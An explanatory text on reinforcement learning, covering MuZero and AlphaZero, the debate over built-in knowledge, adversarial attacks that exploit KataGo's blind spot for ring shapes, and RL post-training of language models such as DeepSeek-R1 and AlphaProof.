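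In training, MuZero follows a recorded game for five moves at a time. After each move, it compares its predicted move probabilities with those the search found, its predicted value with what happened later, and its predicted reward with the actual one. Nothing requires the hidden state to describe the board, so it can omit details of the position that never affect the reward, the value or the best move.

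MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although its network did less computation per position. Its model also worked well in searches far longer than those used in training. The training searches took about 0.1 seconds, but MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules, when each had ten seconds per move.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, a common test for RL programs. On a scale where 100 percent is a human tester's score, MuZero's median was 2,041 percent. The previous record holder, R2D2, which learned without a model, reached 1,921 percent, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. Training took 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of play at the console's normal speed. A version that reused old experience more thoroughly reached a median of 731 percent after 200 million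 frames per game, or about five and a half weeks of play.

Search during play helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because its model was less accurate for Atari. Its Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well with only one, when it chose moves from its policy alone. But search still helped during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version that learned without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

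MuZero learned the rules of Go in a more limited sense than people often suggest. It learned to predict what the rules imply for play, but the game software still enforced them by supplying the legal moves in the current position, ending the game and determining the winner. MuZero worked without the rules only when it searched through possible future moves.

### What DeepMind still built in

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go they had built into AlphaGo Zero, although DeepMind described the program as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Each later program did without some of that knowledge.

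| Built in for board games | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | yes | yes | yes |
| Network matched to the board's grid | yes | yes | yes |
| Legal moves in the current position | yes | yes | yes |
| Rules for ending and scoring real games | yes | yes | yes |
| Rules for simulating future moves | yes | yes | no |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | yes | no | no |

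The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the blank-slate claim was overstated. He treats a system's abilities as the product of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in its method of searching a tree of moves, chose filters that recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board, and used their knowledge of Go to treat rotated positions as equivalent.

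Marcus contrasted the program with DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, which had no tree search, no game rules and no representation designed for a particular game. He doubted that this simpler system could have mastered Go, and inferred that AlphaGo owed part of its success to the extra structure. He didn't test this, but DeepMind's results make it plausible. Changing the network design alone raised the Elo rating by hundreds of points, and search added over 2,000 points to the finished AlphaGo Zero's rating.

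His second argument is that success at Go, chess and shogi is good evidence only about similar problems. All three games have two players, no hidden information, no chance, and a clear winner or a draw. A person who knows Go can also play on a board of another size, try to lose on purpose, or say whether the position is symmetrical without starting again from scratch, but AlphaZero could not.

Marcus thought that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than systems built for only one of them. Less than two years later, MuZero handled both. It combined tree search with a learned model, so he was right if machinery means procedures for learning and planning, but it had less built-in knowledge about particular games than AlphaZero, so he was wrong if machinery means that knowledge.

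The main reply to Marcus relies on this distinction. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) argues that hardly anyone who compared the mind to a blank slate meant that it had no structure. John Locke thought that people are born without ideas, but with faculties such as memory and the ability to combine and compare ideas. Buckner thinks the real dispute is whether the built-in parts are general-purpose or specialised for particular subjects. Silver and colleagues used *tabula rasa* in a similar sense in their 2018 paper on AlphaZero, to mean learning without human knowledge or data specific to the game.

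By that standard, the sequence from AlphaGo Fan to MuZero supports Buckner's view. DeepMind removed human games, hand-designed inputs, symmetries and finally the rules inside the search, and the programs didn't get weaker. The match between the network and the board may also matter less than Marcus supposed. The network's filters suit Go, where stones mainly affect their neighbours, but AlphaZero also succeeded in chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. When the team replaced the grid-shaped list of chess moves with a plain one, the program trained slightly more slowly and reached almost the same final result.

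Marcus regards this kind of reply as a change of definition. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, he complains that people can always make the problem disappear by broadening "empiricism", the view that knowledge comes from experience, to cover every possible process. He has a point about the word, since a system with hand-written tree search is not blank in any ordinary sense. But the distinction between general and specialised structure still matters, because a designer who can reuse the same parts will make faster progress than one who must add new machinery for every subject.

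Richard Sutton, the textbook's co-author, expects reuse to win. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers repeatedly gain in the short run by building in their own knowledge, then lose to general methods that exploit more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He would build in two methods, search and learning. He and Marcus therefore agree that AlphaGo Zero needed its tree search, but disagree about what other problems will require. Marcus expected language to need built-in operations on grammatical trees, three-dimensional vision to need geometric concepts, and social tasks to need a way of representing other minds. Sutton's position has fared better on language, at least, because language models have since learned grammar from text without built-in rules of syntax.

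## Where self-play leaves weaknesses

AlphaGo Zero and its successors improved by learning to beat copies of themselves, which does not guarantee that they play well against everyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that loses to amateurs but won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program.

### Training that goes in circles

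Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the last. If the first version always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version wins all its games against its predecessor, yet the fourth is no better than the first. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they give each player a single number.

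Smaller steps don't help. If a policy plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, then against a copy of itself paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game, rock 0 and scissors −0.1, so policy-gradient training makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors scores best, and the policy keeps circling the even mix of one third each.

The even mix is the solution of the game in a precise sense. Let v(p, q) be the expected result for policy p against opponent q. Then

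worst-case result of p = the smallest v(p, q), over all opponents q

Always playing rock has a worst case of −1, while mixing the three moves evenly has a worst case of 0, the best any policy can guarantee. Average results can hide this difference, because both policies average 0 against a crowd split equally between rock, paper and scissors players.

Rock-paper-scissors and Go are both two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In every finite game of this kind, each player has an equilibrium strategy, whose worst-case result is at least as good as any other strategy's. Some idealised forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium strategy. One is fictitious play, in which each new version of the player is the best reply to the mix of all earlier versions, not just to the latest.

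But the guarantee covers the average of all the versions, not the final one, and it assumes the learner finds a best reply every time. Nobody can compute a best reply in Go, so a neural network only approximates one from the positions its own games reach. With three or more players, even an equilibrium strategy offers no such protection, because two opponents can both change their play in ways that hurt the third player.

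### Why self-play works as well as it does

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, tried to explain why self-play succeeds in so many games despite this. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards the upper end, where the more skilful player usually wins regardless of style, and towards the lower end, where players are trying to lose.

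The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first uses stones to encode an identification number on its own half of the board, then looks up both players' numbers in a table to see whether it should win or lose. These strategies aren't sensible ways to play, but the proof shows that the rules of Go allow cycling.

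"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested whether the range of strategies narrows at higher skill levels by generating about 1,000 computer players for each of several games and comparing their results. The range narrowed as expected in the games that people play for fun. In Blotto, a game from the theory literature in which players divide troops between battlefields, higher levels instead required an ever wider mix of strategies.

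The team then simulated training with a group of players, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. With small groups, training kept cycling among the same players. Above a critical group size, it reached the strongest player in almost all the experiments on real games. By this account, a program needs fewer kinds of opponent if search or human examples let it start near the upper end of the skill range.

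The evidence for Go came from a 3-by-3 board, and none of the sampled players had trained to exploit a particular opponent. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), but it also found cycles among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program.

In ordinary play of the video game StarCraft II, strategies beat each other in cycles. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the defender. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's Grandmaster level in 2019, therefore trained in a league. Its main agents played against a mixture of current and past versions, and also against "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in others, which KataGo's training did not include. An exploiter that lost to every other opponent could still be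 valuable, because the main agents had to learn to stop its attack.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, with additions that make its training far more efficient. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is stronger than any human when it runs more than about 128 search simulations per move.

Their attacker started with a random network and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it ran KataGo's network to predict the reply, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would. The attack therefore required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, then to the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

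The first attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute. Against KataGo without search, it won 99.9 percent of games through a quirk of the scoring rules. KataGo passed, which let the game end, while a few doomed enemy stones were still in its territory. Human players would remove those stones before counting, but under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained them. Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too early, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

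The researchers repeated the training against the patched program. Training the second attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, at most 14 percent of what KataGo's training had taken, and a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Unlike the first attacker, it didn't rely on passing, and it also beat the unpatched KataGo. It used 600 simulations per move in these tests.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
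|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo but did not remove its weakness, and ten million simulations already take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations and gave it a billion to find the saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

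In a typical game, the attacker plays badly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own chances passes 90 percent within ten moves. The attacker then places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker encloses the ring from outside. KataGo's estimate often stays above 99 percent until one move before the attacker captures the ring. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its stones until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

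David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to a ring several times as information travels around the loop, and so rates the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but left the score, the safety of every group and the best moves almost the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The ring shape therefore misleads the network, though this doesn't prove that double counting is the reason.

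Self-play probably had little chance to correct the error. Rings are rare in normal games, and when KataGo plays itself, both sides overestimate how safe rings are, so the side that could capture one doesn't try to.

The attacker is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So a modest amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, as in rock-paper-scissors. This fits poorly with the spinning-top account, which predicts few cycles among the strongest players. Either Go has many cycles even near the highest level of play, or KataGo is weaker than its results against people suggest.

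People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that the team did not run. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

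### Three attempts at repair

After the attack became public, Wu had a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 percent, start from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two repairs of their own. They trained new attackers against each repaired program, since a defence that stops only earlier attacks is of limited use. The table shows their strongest results. Its first row gives a lower share of compute than the earlier paper because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute.

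| Target | Target's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

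In the attack on the December 2023 version, which didn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could capture one back. The rules forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier board position. KataGo made this mistake even though its input marks such moves as forbidden. The attack worked much less well against deeper search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, people also find it hard to carry out against a program that searches more.

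For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to stop it, much like AlphaStar's training with exploiters and main agents. In every round, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it was training against. The next attacker then changed the ring's size or position, or the stones inside it. Such changes hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo's defense against one kind of ring worked poorly against the next. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited the number of rounds.

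The third repair changed the network's architecture to test whether it caused the weakness. KataGo's network, like AlphaGo's, uses filters that each cover a small area, so it may have learned a local rule for safety that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program from scratch through self-play, and estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 simulations per move. It was also vulnerable to rings, and became more so as it grew stronger. The original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer program without further training.

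The filters are therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but their experiments can't separate it from a more general limit of neural networks. The compute figure for this attacker is high mostly because it includes the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer program.

The repairs did make attacks harder. An attacker that trained without access to the intermediate rounds won 81 percent of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 simulations per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Many more rounds might close the gap. The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024.

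More recent results outside Go are mixed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that programs trained through self-play on small poker games did badly when an adversary removed selected moves, and that more training didn't help. That adversary changes the rules, though, while KataGo's attacker only places stones. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against an adapting attacker became more resistant to attacks outside their training data than models trained against a fixed one. But the Go repairs also looked successful until someone trained a new attacker against the finished program.

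### Is KataGo superhuman?

One reading of these results is that a high average can hide mistakes no competent person would make. Tseng and colleagues turn this into a standard, calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in its games where an ordinary skilled player, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do much better. They judge that an amateur could stop these attacks virtually every time, so none of the programs they tested meets the standard.

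The opposing view is that the test was unfair. The attacker needed unlimited access to a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. Nobody has been able to play a million games against a human champion who doesn't learn from them, so we don't know what weaknesses such a search would find. Many players had also used KataGo since 2019, apparently without exploiting the flaw. If a fatal ring arose by chance in one game in 10,000, it would lower KataGo's win rate by about 0.01 percentage points, too small a change to show up in any rating.

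The objection about access is only partly right, because finding the weakness took a great deal of access but using it did not. Pelrine needed only game records, and the attacker won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, a program it had never trained on. Rarity is a good defence only while opponents aren't looking for the flaw. A person might fall for the trap once, but a strong player who had lost a ring that way would watch for it in the next game, whereas the program on KGS lost 14 times.

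Pelrine did not outplay KataGo at ordinary Go, and nobody else does, so the title of one commentary, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, goes too far. "Superhuman" is accurate if it means that a program beats the best people when they play normally, but not if it means that the program's judgment is at least as good as a person's in every position.

For AlphaGo itself, only the first meaning has much evidence. Lee Sedol's win in game four hinted at a weakness, but outsiders never had a copy of the program in which to look for others. Wang and colleagues cite the closest test, in which Finbarr Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Their attacker won 65 percent of its games when the replica used 800 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica's strength at this setting was somewhere between that of a top-300 player in the world and slightly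 above that of the best player.

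## Reinforcement learning in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. In the terms used for Go, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human writing, much as AlphaGo's supervised policy network learned to predict human moves. As in AlphaGo's training, reinforcement learning comes next, and it makes answers that earn high rewards more likely.

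Defining the reward is the hard part of applying reinforcement learning (RL) to language models. Go has rules that determine who won, but there is no such rule for deciding which of two condolence letters is better. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods that developers use after pretraining: supervised learning from example answers, training on human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards.

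### Rewards from human preferences

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo formula in different units. One point of score equals about 174 Elo points, so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73 percent of their comparisons. The language model then writes new answers and receives their scores as rewards.

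Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their reviewers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model only predicts human judgement, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Developers therefore usually lower the reward by a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their values at the start of reinforcement learning.

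### Verifiable rewards

A program can check some answers by comparing the final number in a solution with the known result, or by running submitted code against a set of tests. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RL with verifiable rewards as much the same procedure as RLHF, with a scoring function in place of the reward model. The function returns a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

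This reward is similar to the one in Go, a single number at the end of a long series of choices. It also takes very little computation, so a developer can score millions of answers.

### One update with GRPO

REINFORCE works better with a baseline, the result the program expected. AlphaGo's baseline came from its value network. For a language model, a value network would usually be about as large as the model itself, and it would have to predict from a half-written solution whether the final answer will be right. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided this in 2024 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

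A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones.

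| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success changes the model more than a common one, as it did with the value-network baseline. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

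GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The method maximises the average, over the group, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β × (drift from a reference model)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20 percent doesn't increase the objective any further, so the update stops raising it.

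When a language model is rewarded only for the final answer to a math problem, training reinforces a wrong step if the model later corrects it and reaches the right answer. In the same way, training on a won game of Go reinforces a blunder made during the game.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested how much a pretrained model could improve by training on a verifiable reward, without example solutions. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They used GRPO to train it on mathematics, programming and logic, and called the result R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format, and neither favored a particular way of reasoning.

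Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers in total, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent.

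R1-Zero's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the team did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in its reasoning. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 updates, when the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the improvement came from allowing longer solutions.

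R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the team alternated supervised learning with RL:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| V3-Base after a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| + RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
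| + supervised learning on mixed tasks | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| + RL on all tasks (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), R1's supervised stage on mixed tasks used about 800,000 samples, including the model's own best answers. R1 ended up slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME problems and far better at general requests, but worse on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics contest, where it scored 78.8 percent to R1-Zero's 88.1. Human-style examples made the model more useful without clearly making it better at reasoning, which fits the AlphaGo Zero result that human games were unnecessary for strong play.

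Some of the jump from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, in the last column, may reflect a closer match to what language-model judges rate highly. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and R1's final stage added a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind kept more of AlphaGo in AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof.

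Murphy describes the system as an RL problem. The state consists of the facts proved so far and the current goal. An action is a tactic, a proof step such as applying a known theorem or splitting the goal into cases. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. A language model pretrained on mathematics, Lean and other code proposes tactics, and an AlphaZero-style search explores where they lead. The network is then trained on the successful proofs. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic may leave two goals to prove instead of one, so a position is only as good as its hardest remaining goal.

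AlphaGo could generate as many games as it needed through self-play, but AlphaProof needed problems written in the formal language Lean, and mathematicians had written few. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this led to a training set of 80 million formal problems. A faulty translation was still useful if it was a valid Lean statement, because AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving it.

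For very hard problems, AlphaProof kept learning after it was given the problem. It generated many variants, such as simpler cases, and ran a new round of RL on them alone. By contrast, AlphaGo's weights stayed fixed during its matches.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

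*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes later systems. Harmonic's Aristotle, which also uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

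Tree search was not the only way to reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini's Deep Think mode also did so in 2025, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Hassabis says its approach was inspired by AlphaGo, but doesn't specify which parts the two share.

### The missing opponent and the missing tree

Most language models lack two things that made AlphaGo Zero work. The table compares them, using DeepSeek-R1-Zero as the example of a language model.

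| Part | AlphaGo | R1-Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts by imitating people | yes | yes | yes |
| Automatic reward at the end | yes | yes | yes |
| Value network | yes | no | yes |
| Tree search | yes | no | yes |
| Opponent | earlier versions | none | none |

DeepSeek's researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search and reported that it failed. A Go position has at most 361 moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could explore, but it then tended to get stuck on inferior ones. They also couldn't train a value network good enough to guide it. Search gets more reliable feedback in Lean, which rejects an invalid tactic at once and shows exactly what remains to prove.

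R1-Zero's long solutions partly replace tree search, since the model can try an approach, reject it and start another within one text. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, R1-Zero has no separate search whose results could serve as training targets for each step.

An opponent that improves along with the learner supplies problems of suitable difficulty. Without one, somebody has to find new questions as the model gets better. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has the same model write the questions and answer them. For each question, the model must predict the output of a short computer program, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the program checks the answer.

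The question writer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that a question nobody solves earns 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the writer gets 0.75. The reward therefore favours hard but solvable questions, which a model can learn from in GRPO-style training. In backgammon, an evenly matched opponent similarly kept the task hard but possible.

Absolute Zero trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way without any human-written problems. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics, a subject it hadn't practised. Larger models gained more, with an overall improvement of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

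*R-Zero*, from later in 2025, describes training a model without a program to check its answers. One copy of the model wrote mathematics questions and another answered them, with the most common answer to each treated as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the rules score a game between experts as reliably as one between beginners.

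Other researchers have given language models a real opponent. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model trained only by playing a simplified form of poker against itself improved by about 8.6 percent on mathematics tests. In a December 2025 paper on software agents, Wei and colleagues had one model insert bugs into real programs and then learn to repair them. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults.

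Self-play works for language models, but the gains so far are modest compared with AlphaGo Zero's rise from random play to superhuman strength. All of these models also started with pretraining on human text.

### Does RL add ability?

AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, so its skill must have come from its training and search. With a language model, the skill could have been there already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt,

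pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time usually fails on a single attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it should raise the success rate on one attempt (pass@1) much more than the chance of at least one success in 256 (pass@256).

Yue and colleagues found this in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows test scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, at several points in training. The model hadn't trained on the test problems.

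| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 updates | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 updates | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 updates | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model trained with RL performed nearly three times as well as the original model when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had 256. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, improved performance at both low and high numbers of attempts.

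The original model may have reached some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. Among the problems each model answered and whose solutions they could judge clearly, the original model had at least one valid solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. The evidence is weaker for their claim that every solution of the trained model already exists in the original, because they directly compared solution probabilities on only two problems.

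AlphaGo's RL policy network had apparently lost variety in a similar way, which made it less useful than the supervised network for suggesting moves to the search.

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. A 1,000-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can be any of 10^5,000 sequences, compared with about 10^360 for Go. Almost all of these answers are nonsense, so choosing tokens at random would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem, but it also limits the model's attempts to answers to which it already assigns high probability.

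RL can still take a model well beyond its original abilities. Suppose a problem needs three independent steps, each of which the model gets right 10 percent of the time. It solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, so GRPO with 16 answers per problem would almost never see a success. If RL on easier problems first raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model will solve the full problem 73 percent of the time without having been shown a solution.

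Longer training has produced results like this. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the reference model so that the drift penalty wouldn't hold back training. The trained model almost always solved some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains in pass@k were smallest where the original model had been strong, and on some mathematics tests pass@k fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Also, a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2 percent.

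*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) removes much of this uncertainty by using artificial problems, so the researchers knew everything the model had seen. RL expanded what the model could solve when given many attempts, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already solve. RL could help the model apply a skill in a new kind of setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in direct response to Yue and colleagues, that a suitable sequence of training tasks can take a model beyond its starting point.

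People who train these models give pretraining and related stages much of the credit for RL's success. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them in September why RL had worked better than most of the field expected a year earlier: John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. Zhang summarises their answers in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese report on the conversation.

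Millidge pointed to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model learns from large amounts of machine-written reasoning. He estimated that mid-training already takes the model 80 percent of the way to its final form. He also thought it helps that the reward carries so little information. Supervised learning trains the model to match every token of an example, including the many that don't matter, whereas RL conveys only whether the answer was right. This lack of information is usually considered a weakness of rewards, and his argument makes sense only for a model that already succeeds fairly often, because a beginner would learn little from such a reward.

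O'Neill said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5 percent to 90 percent, and that averaging over dozens of tasks makes progress look smooth. At a 0.5 percent success rate, a model has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' measure, most of these tasks would therefore count as solvable before RL, although nobody could have relied on the model for any of them. Much of the dispute is about whether having an ability means succeeding at least once in many attempts or succeeding reliably.

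Schulman mentioned a cost that fits the pass@k results. After RL, models reuse the same themes and character names in their stories.

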